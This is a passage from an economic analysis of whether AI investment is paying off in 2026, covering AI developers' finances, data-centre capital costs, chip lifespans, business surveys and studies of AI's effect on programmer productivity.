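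These payments are still small compared with the cost of construction. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, while the four largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure was over $210 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the hyperscalers will collect rent on the new equipment for several years. But much of that rent will have to come from AI developers, so the hyperscalers' return depends partly on whether developers can pay.

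### Anthropic is close to breaking even

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its filing to go public, and added third-quarter figures a week later. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion.

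| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | about $1.70 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The revenue and operating results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the second-quarter computing cost comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The first-quarter cost is the half-year total of $8.945 billion, from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), minus the second-quarter cost. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still taking in only 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing.

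Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic kept 15% of its revenue as profit in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. These figures use the company's own adjusted measure, which also leaves out pay in shares. That makes them too favourable as a test of whether AI pays its way, because a company that pays its staff in shares is giving them part of the business instead of cash.

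The net loss of about $80.7 billion that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 is the largest loss in the accounts but the least relevant to whether the company is earning back what it spends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Tully calculates that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in those six months, and that $3.45 billion remained after capital expenditure.

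That cash figure looks better than the hyperscalers' partly because Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Its suppliers paid for the buildings and chips in advance, and Anthropic pays them back over the length of its contracts.

### OpenAI is losing more

OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures, which come from leaks and press reports, are less certain than Anthropic's. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The company therefore spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

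OpenAI's loss has since grown. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at $13.5 billion in the latest quarter alone. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. If both figures refer to the same quarter, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for each dollar of revenue. That ratio is slightly lower than in 2025, but the business is now much larger.

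Growth could close this gap, but in early December 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Annualised revenue is an estimate of what a company would take in over a year at its current pace. OpenAI bases its figure on active subscriptions and a projection of how much customers will use its products.

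According to Huxiu, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has also cut the target for its current fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI's revenue had risen by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters. In December the company announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. Advertising now brings in $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion, but that is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. Even if the company's costs stopped rising today, its revenue would have to nearly double, to about $94 billion a year, for it to break even.

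### Serving a model and training the next one

A developer can make a good profit on each answer its model gives and still lose money overall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that from revenue of $16.3 billion leaves $13.9 billion, a margin of 85%, the same figure as in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Inference is therefore very profitable, at least as Anthropic accounts for it.

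*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's computing bill went to serving customers. If the whole $2.4 billion was for computing, the other $6.5 billion or so of the bill went mostly to research and development, which includes training new models. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is larger than the entire computing bill, so it probably includes other research costs. Staff, sales and other expenses came to about $8 billion, which turned the profit on inference into an operating loss.

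The 85% margin depends on an estimate of how Anthropic divides its computers' time between customers and research. If half of the research computing were needed to keep current models competitive, the margin would be about 65%, which would still be a healthy profit on each sale.

It is harder to decide how to count the cost of training. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, which then earns $100 million a month more than it costs to run. The model pays for itself in ten months, and if customers use it for 15 months, it makes a profit of $500 million. But suppose the developer also spends $3 billion training a successor during the first model's first year of sales. The first model brings in $1.2 billion that year after running costs, so the developer's accounts show a loss of $1.8 billion, even though the first model was a good investment.

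If a rival's better model wins a developer's customers after eight months, the developer's own model never recovers its training cost. The developer can't avoid this by cutting its training budget, because it would then have nothing competitive to sell. In that case, training is a running cost, like rent, and the margin on inference alone overstates how profitable the business is. Optimists think instead that each model pays off, and they attribute the developers' losses to spending on a larger next model.

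Events in 2026 suggest that customers switch providers quickly. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when, according to Mowshowitz, users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. OpenAI's growth stalled in the fourth quarter after its next model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received. Each company's revenue growth appears to depend heavily on its latest release, so neither can safely stop training new models.

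### How much an investment has to earn

A data centre that earns back exactly what it cost has still lost money for its owner, who could have earned a return elsewhere. The yearly return that investors require is called the cost of capital. If a company invests an amount K, its cost of capital is r, and the asset lasts n years, the operating cash the asset must bring in each year is

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

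Operating cash here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before depreciation. Banks use the same formula to set loan payments. It assumes that the asset earns the same amount every year and is worth nothing at the end.

For $100 billion of chips with a three-year life and a 10% cost of capital, the formula gives about $40.2 billion a year. After one year, the owner has to recover the original $100 billion plus a $10 billion return, and the first $40.2 billion of income reduces that to $69.8 billion. The second year's return raises the balance to $76.8 billion, and that year's income cuts it to $36.6 billion. The third year's return raises it to $40.2 billion, which the final year's income covers exactly.

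| Life of the chips | Operating cash needed each year on $100 billion at 10% |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $40.2 billion |
| 4 years | $31.5 billion |
| 5 years | $26.4 billion |
| 6 years | $23.0 billion |

The panel says that AI is "not yet" paying its way, and the delay raises the income it has to earn later, because chips bought before customers need them lose part of their useful life. If chips with a five-year life earned nothing in their first two years, they would have to bring in about $48.7 billion in each of the remaining three, compared with $26.4 billion a year if they had earned from the start.

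### How long do AI chips last?

To cover their cost, chips that last three years have to earn about 50% more each year than chips that last five. Nobody knows which lifespan is closer to the truth, because the newest AI chips have not been in use that long. The dispute is mainly about how long chips remain worth running, since they can often work for years after better ones appear.

The assumed life of the chips also affects reported profits through depreciation. A company that depreciates $100 billion of chips over six years instead of three reports $16.7 billion more profit before tax in each of the first three years.

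Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that the hyperscalers were assuming too long a life for their equipment. He pointed out that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, but Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years at about the same time.

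Chips may have longer useful lives because their owners can move them to easier work as they age. An owner might use new chips to train a frontier model, then use them a few years later to run smaller models for customers who don't need the best one. The chip-rental company CoreWeave reported in late 2025 that when a contract for a large group of older chips ended, it rented them out again for nearly the original price.

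Anthropic's third quarter supports this view for now. The company paid extra for computing power at short notice because capacity was scarce, and when capacity is scarce, customers rent even old chips. But the shortage may not last, given how much capacity the hyperscalers are building. If supply overtakes demand, rents will fall first for the chips that cost the most to run per answer, which are usually the oldest.

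A limited electricity supply can also shorten a chip's useful life. Suppose a data centre can draw only 100 megawatts, and a new chip does three times as much work per unit of electricity as an old one. Replacing the old chips would triple the centre's output without a new power line. The owner might scrap chips that still work and cover their running costs, because new ones would do more with the same electricity.

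### Falling prices

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on one test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

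Cheaper AI can raise or lower sellers' revenue, depending on how many new uses become worthwhile at the lower price. Suppose customers buy a million answers a day at 13 cents each, for $130,000. A year later, an answer of the same quality costs 1 cent. If customers now buy 20 million answers a day, daily revenue rises to $200,000. If they buy only 8 million, it falls to $80,000.

Many uses of AI probably make sense only at a low price. A company would not pay 30 cents per email to have a model check its incoming mail, but it might well pay a small fraction of a cent. Software agents take many steps to complete a task, so they use far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question, and they become practical only when each step is cheap.

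But cheap competition limits how long a developer can charge a high price for any one model. A model that is the best in January may have rivals by December that do the same work for a tenth of the price. The developer can keep its prices up by releasing a better model, but then it has to pay for training again. Lower costs don't necessarily help its margin either, since its competitors' costs fall as well.

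According to Nolan's report on Anthropic's accounts, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other changes, chiefly heavier use, must have added about $6 billion. This is good evidence that growing demand has so far outweighed falling prices at Anthropic, but it covers only one quarter and one of the most successful AI sellers.

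Data-centre owners are better protected than developers from the falling cost of AI. Part of the fall comes from better software, which lets the same chip produce more or better answers, so chip rents need not fall anywhere near 13-fold a year. Some of the rest comes from better chips, which do reduce the value of older ones.

### What future revenue would have to be

The capital-recovery formula gives a rough estimate of the revenue needed to justify current spending. The four largest hyperscalers expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The estimate assumes that $600 billion of that is for AI, and that 65% of the $600 billion goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Google in the third quarter. The remaining 35% pays for buildings and power supplies, which might last 20 years. The estimate also assumes a 10% cost of capital, and that owners keep 60 cents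 of every dollar of rent after running costs.

AI developers that rent computing have to earn enough to pay for it. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, when it spent about half of its revenue on computing. If other developers need a similar ratio to make a profit, their revenue has to be about twice what they pay in rent.

| Life of the servers | Operating cash owners need each year | Rent they must charge each year | What AI customers must pay each year |
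|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $181 billion | $302 billion | $605 billion |
| 5 years | $128 billion | $213 billion | $425 billion |
| 6 years | $114 billion | $190 billion | $381 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, for a total of about $118 billion. If the equipment that four companies are buying in 2026 lasts five years, customers would have to pay about 3.6 times that total in each of those years to justify the spending. If the four companies spent another $600 billion on AI in 2027, the amount required would double.

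This comparison exaggerates the gap because the hyperscalers also earn income from AI that doesn't come from Anthropic and OpenAI. They sell AI through their own products and rent chips to other companies, and better-targeted advertising may be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Google and Meta. If these uses covered half the cost of the 2026 equipment, the two developers' customers would need to pay about $213 billion a year. That is less than double the developers' current revenue, although that revenue also has to pay for equipment from earlier years.

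Growth on this scale is possible. To rise 3.6-fold in two years, revenue must grow by about 90% a year, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter. But such growth can stop abruptly, as it did at OpenAI for two months, and Anthropic expects its own growth rate to decline.

Anthropic has less time to wait for sales to grow than a company that can cut its costs when sales disappoint. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If it paid this evenly over ten years and kept spending half its revenue on computing, it would need about $180 billion in revenue a year, more than two and a half times its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and thinks it could struggle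 to pay if demand is close to saturation.

By Tully's count, Anthropic must pay about $441 billion under computing contracts it cannot cancel, whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn reports that its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases in June 2026, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. To make its income more predictable, Anthropic is now offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

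## Are the companies that use AI seeing a return?

Customers who pay Anthropic and OpenAI come out ahead only if AI cuts their other costs or brings in more sales. If the panel's second ground refers to these customers, it means that such gains do not show up in their returns, as Constantin reports. Company accounts are precise, but they mix the effect of AI with everything else that happens to a business. Managers who try to isolate AI's effect often have to guess.

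### Profits outside the largest technology companies

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, goes further than the panel. On 24 October 2026 he wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology.

Slok compares the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at these seven companies and flat at the others. According to Fortune (2026), the seven companies' margins rose from about 15% in the first quarter of 2023 to 25% in the first quarter of 2026, while the others' stayed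 around 10%.

This comparison does not separate sellers of AI from users very well. Nvidia's profits come from selling chips, and the 493 include other sellers, such as Oracle and Broadcom. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) gets closer to ordinary users by looking at individual sectors. Margins have stayed near 6% in consumer staples and near 8% in consumer discretionary goods, and they have halved in health care since 2015.

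Margins are also an imprecise test of AI's returns. Much of the period covered by the health care figure came before generative AI, so other forces can move margins a long way. AI might have saved hospitals and insurers money while their other costs rose faster. Flat margins rule out a large gain that companies kept, unless something else offset it, but they don't rule out a small one. Slok's data also leave out private companies. He notes that companies with venture capital are spending more and more on AI, and any return they earn would not appear in the S&P 500 data.

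Slok's employer, Apollo, has a financial interest in the subject, though that interest does not clearly favour one answer. Apollo (2026) describes itself as a "key financing partner" for innovative sectors, so it could lose money if AI disappoints. But it also sells investments in private markets, which may look more attractive to clients who worry about the share prices of listed AI companies.

Stock analysts apparently don't expect AI to raise earnings outside tech soon. Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* shows that their earnings forecasts for the 493 companies barely moved after April 2025, while those for the seven rose significantly. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, is more hopeful and expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy. His forecast is compatible with Slok's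 account, which is about the present.

### McKinsey's survey

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in business across 97 countries online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among other things, it asked whether AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of operating profit.

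About 37% said that it had, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% were what McKinsey calls high performers, which attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its effect as significant. That share had not changed either, even though 44% of organisations with any AI were using it across the whole enterprise, up from 38%.

These answers can be consistent with Slok's "zero", because gains of this size would hardly affect average margins. A company with $1 billion in revenue and a 10% margin earns $100 million, so 5% of its profit is $5 million, or half a percentage point of margin. Suppose that the high performers owe 10% of their profit to AI, and that the other 31% who see an effect owe 2% of theirs to it. If all the companies are the same size, AI then accounts for only 0.12 percentage points of the average 10% margin, which is too little to detect in Slok's data.

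More respondents saw gains in particular departments. Among those whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had lowered costs there in the past year. The figure was 38% for service operations and 37% for manufacturing, and most of the savings were 10% or less. In marketing and sales, 37% said AI had raised revenue. A real saving of 5% in one department can be too small to notice in the whole company's profit.

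The 37% is probably too high for businesses in general. Nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly use AI, and more than a third worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. By contrast, a US Census Bureau survey found that only 18% of American businesses, most of which are small, used AI in December 2025. McKinsey's respondents also estimated AI's contribution themselves, and people who sponsor a project have reason to overestimate its results.

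McKinsey found that nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that companies need to transform their businesses instead of just adopting tools. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its commercial interest matters most for this conclusion because companies hire it to help with such transformations. The comparison also includes only 92 high performers, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money, whether or not the redesign increases their profits.

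### Executives on productivity and jobs

Economists working with several central banks surveyed a more representative sample for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most of them chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The American and British executives took part unpaid, and staff confirmed their positions by telephone. Those two panels' reports on sales and employment have closely tracked national figures over the past decade.

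The executives estimated how AI had affected their firm's productivity and employment over three years. The productivity question, which the Bank of England reproduces in its slides, was about "the volume of sales per employee". The executives chose from five answers, and the economists counted a small effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

Among the executives, 89% reported no effect on productivity, and the average gain was 0.29% over the three years. If the other 11% had each reported a gain of 2.5%, the average would have been about the same, at 0.275%. Because 31% of the firms did not use AI, the share of users that noticed an effect was higher, at about 16%. More than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment, and the average effect was close to zero.

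The survey does not measure profit. A firm can sell more per employee but earn less if its software bill grows faster, or earn more on the same sales by cutting other costs. The three-year window also starts around the time ChatGPT appeared, so it covers long periods when few firms used generative AI and the tools were much weaker than in late 2026.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected productivity to rise by about 2.3%. Yotzov and colleagues take these forecasts seriously because executives on the panels have predicted their own sales and hiring well, but the effects of AI may be harder to predict. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had.

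An American survey from the same winter suggests that the answer depends on how the question is asked. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 finance executives. The executives first reported how much AI had changed output per worker and then, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a second estimate of the change in productivity. For example, if AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.2%, revenue per worker rose by about 1.2%.

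| Average productivity gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| As executives reported it directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| As their answers on revenue and employment imply | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The executives thus believed that AI had raised their workers' productivity by about three times as much as their own figures for revenue and staff implied. Baslandze and colleagues think most of the missing gain will come later. Better work may take time to increase sales, and the revenue-based gain expected for 2026 equals the gain that executives already perceived in 2025. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, so the two could also match simply because the executives were optimistic.

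The averages also don't show how few firms gained. For at least three-quarters of the firms, the revenue-based estimate for 2025 was zero or negative, which is consistent with Yotzov and colleagues' finding that most firms noticed no effect.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

A much bleaker figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, published in summer 2025 by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The project, which develops technology for networks of AI agents, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many people retold this as a 95% failure rate for pilot projects. The figure was still circulating a year later, when Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ принёс бизнесу меньше денег, чем ожидали*, put it in a headline about companies that had seen no return.

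The evidence was thin for such a sweeping claim. NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 responses from senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. The leaders who responded were not a random sample of business leaders, because they had chosen to attend a conference and agreed to answer questions.

The definition of success was also strict. A custom AI tool had to get past the pilot stage and show a measurable effect, which the researchers looked for about six months later. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that had not run a pilot, and about 40% had not evaluated a tool at all.

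General-purpose chatbots did much better, and about 40% of organisations had put them into use. The research also ended in mid-2025, before most companies had much experience with agents that can carry out long tasks. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about returns even in 2025, and almost no evidence about returns in late 2026.

### More favourable reports

Some evidence from the second half of 2026 is more encouraging. In August, PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site, published *Enterprise AI Gains Ground, but Scale Remains Uneven*, a report based on a survey of large American companies. It found that AI investments were exceeding the companies' expectations, though an investment can exceed low expectations without covering its cost.

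PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* puts the payback period, the time it takes for savings and extra income to equal the original spending, at five to six years. For generative AI, that figure must be largely a forecast, since companies have had the tools for only about four years.

A company that gets its money back in five years gains 20% of its outlay each year. At a 10% cost of capital, the capital-recovery formula used earlier for data centres shows that these gains would have to last about seven years and three months to cover both the outlay and the cost of capital. With a six-year payback, they would have to last more than nine and a half years. The software may be obsolete in two years, although the reorganised work and cleaned-up data behind it may last longer.

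Companies' willingness to keep paying for AI is another favourable sign. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to increase AI investment over the next year. The Information's *Businesses Still Don't See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says* quotes an executive at the consulting firm EY who had not met a client that wanted to slow its spending. Yet EY also finds that businesses are still not seeing substantial revenue gains or cost reductions. Higher budgets alone don't show whether managers keep spending because they see benefits that don't appear in the accounts, because they expect returns later, or because they are afraid of falling behind.

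### Why useful tools may not raise profits

Many companies have spent too little on AI for any return to be visible. The median firm surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues spent $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026, while median revenue was $46 million. At those medians, even a 300% return in 2026 would add only $105,000, or about 0.2% of revenue. Large companies spend more, but often still a small share of their revenue. In McKinsey's survey, 28% of respondents said their organisations put more than 10% of their technology budget into AI. For a company that spends 4% of its revenue on technology, 10% of that budget is 0.4% of revenue.

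**Saved time.** Faster work raises a company's profit only if the company sells more or spends less. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each cost $80,000 a year, and it buys each of them an AI subscription for $360 a year. If everyone saves two hours of a 40-hour week, the saved time is worth $400,000 a year. But if the company keeps all its staff and sells no more than before, its profit falls by the $36,000 it paid for the subscriptions. If the saved time lets it avoid replacing one employee who leaves, its profit rises by $44,000, about a ninth of what the time is worth.

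The surveys support this explanation fairly well. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit, and two-thirds reported little or no AI-related change in their organisation's headcount. Baslandze and colleagues also found little effect on costs. Cutting labour costs was one of the weaker reasons executives gave for investing in AI, behind efficiency and better decisions. The main doubt is that workers may overestimate the time they save, which would produce the same gap between reported productivity and profit.

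**Integration costs.** Companies have to train staff, prepare data and reorganise work before AI can help them much, and most of these costs come before the benefits. Fortune reports that Slok blames the slow returns partly on regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 36% of the firms that had not invested in AI said their workforce lacked the training, and 36% had privacy concerns. Large firms expected to put 31% of their 2026 AI spending into developing their own systems, which takes longer to pay off than a ready-made subscription. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* adds that returns take time to reach a company's income statement.

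This is good evidence that integration is costly, but it doesn't prove that profits will follow. The share of McKinsey's respondents reporting a profit effect stayed flat between 2025 and 2026, when it should have risen if a year's delay were enough. The delay may be longer, or new projects may keep adding costs while older ones start to make money.

AI developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Michael Chui of McKinsey says that bills for coding agents and other demanding uses have grown because the number of tokens companies use has risen faster than the price per token has fallen.

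One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI. High performers reported limiting coding agents for this reason about three times as often as others, so costs seem to be the greatest constraint where companies use AI heavily and profitably. According to Lichtenberg, Slok also thinks mainstream companies are starting to treat tokens as a cost that reduces margins. Rising bills can therefore explain disappointing returns at some heavy users, but are unlikely to explain them at a firm that spends $35,000 a year.

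**Competition.** Companies may pass their savings on to customers, as in the bookkeeping example, because their rivals have the same tools. Margins would then stay flat, as Slok found, but they would also stay flat if AI saved nothing. Revenue per worker helps to distinguish the two cases. When the bookkeeping firms cut staff hours and prices together, their sales per hour still rose by 4%, because labour was only part of their costs. Slok found no such rise at the 493 companies, which suggests that they have not made large cuts in labour and passed on the savings. However, they could have kept their staff, produced more and charged lower prices.

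Price cuts could also explain part of the gap that Baslandze and colleagues found. If workers produce 2% more and prices fall by 2%, revenue per worker stays about the same, but executives would be right to say that output rose. To distinguish price cuts from delayed sales or wishful thinking, researchers would have to compare prices at companies that adopted AI with those at similar companies that did not.

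Some of the gains may go to other companies instead of consumers. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If that organisation and the software company are both in the S&P 500, the software company's lost profit offsets the organisation's savings, and the average margin barely changes.

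## How much does AI raise output in studies of workers and firms?

Surveys of executives involve a lot of guesswork. Researchers can avoid some of it by comparing similar work done with and without AI. They often find large gains on single tasks, but smaller gains in the output of finished products. A large Danish study found no effect on pay or working hours.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from software development, because programmers took up AI early and their systems record every change they make. AI probably helps programmers more than it helps most other workers, so these studies test a favourable case.

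### Two tests of older models

The best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies in customer chats, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best agents gained little speed and gave slightly worse answers.

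In customer support, solving the customer's problem is almost the whole product, so there is no later stage at which the gain could be lost. But the study covers only one company, and the AI assistant used there ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, which is older than ChatGPT, so the study is weak evidence about the size of the gain in 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, as the programmer Willison describes on his blog. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR (2026), with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20%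 faster.

Random assignment makes this result hard to dismiss for those developers and tools. But the developers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and the tools are now well over a year old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero.

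METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks they would have hated to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to estimate how long each task took. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates.

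This bias makes AI's effect look too small, because the keenest users stay away from a study that asks them to give up AI for half their tasks. Studies that only observe who uses AI usually overstate its effect, since the users tend to be keen and productive people.

Users' own estimates do not establish how much AI raises output. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

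Researchers also disagree about who gains most. In customer support, beginners did, but Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the less experienced used AI more but the experienced got the productivity gains. This may be because a beginner at a help desk can often send a suggested reply unchanged, while a programmer has to notice when plausible code is wrong.

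### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

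Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more.

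The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools. They give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a numerical target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes did not rise.

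The steady revert rate is limited evidence of quality, because engineers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, and people at this company were looking at less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Faults that make the software harder to maintain might also take years to appear.

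The company was also close to a best case, with no limit on AI spending and plenty of new code. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, were slower when they used AI.

Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month, the April spending is about 7% of that. A 46% increase in useful output would be worth more than six times what the tool cost, and even a 14% increase would be worth twice what it cost. This rough estimate assumes that an extra pull request is worth as much to customers as an earlier one, which He and colleagues could not measure.

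### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the gain at stages closer to the customer. It combines public records from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with data on AI use from GitHub's owner, Microsoft. The sample of more than 100,000 developers covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and submit a finished pull request.

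The economists matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. They did not use current non-adopters for comparison, because many of those might be using AI without leaving a trace.

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
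| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

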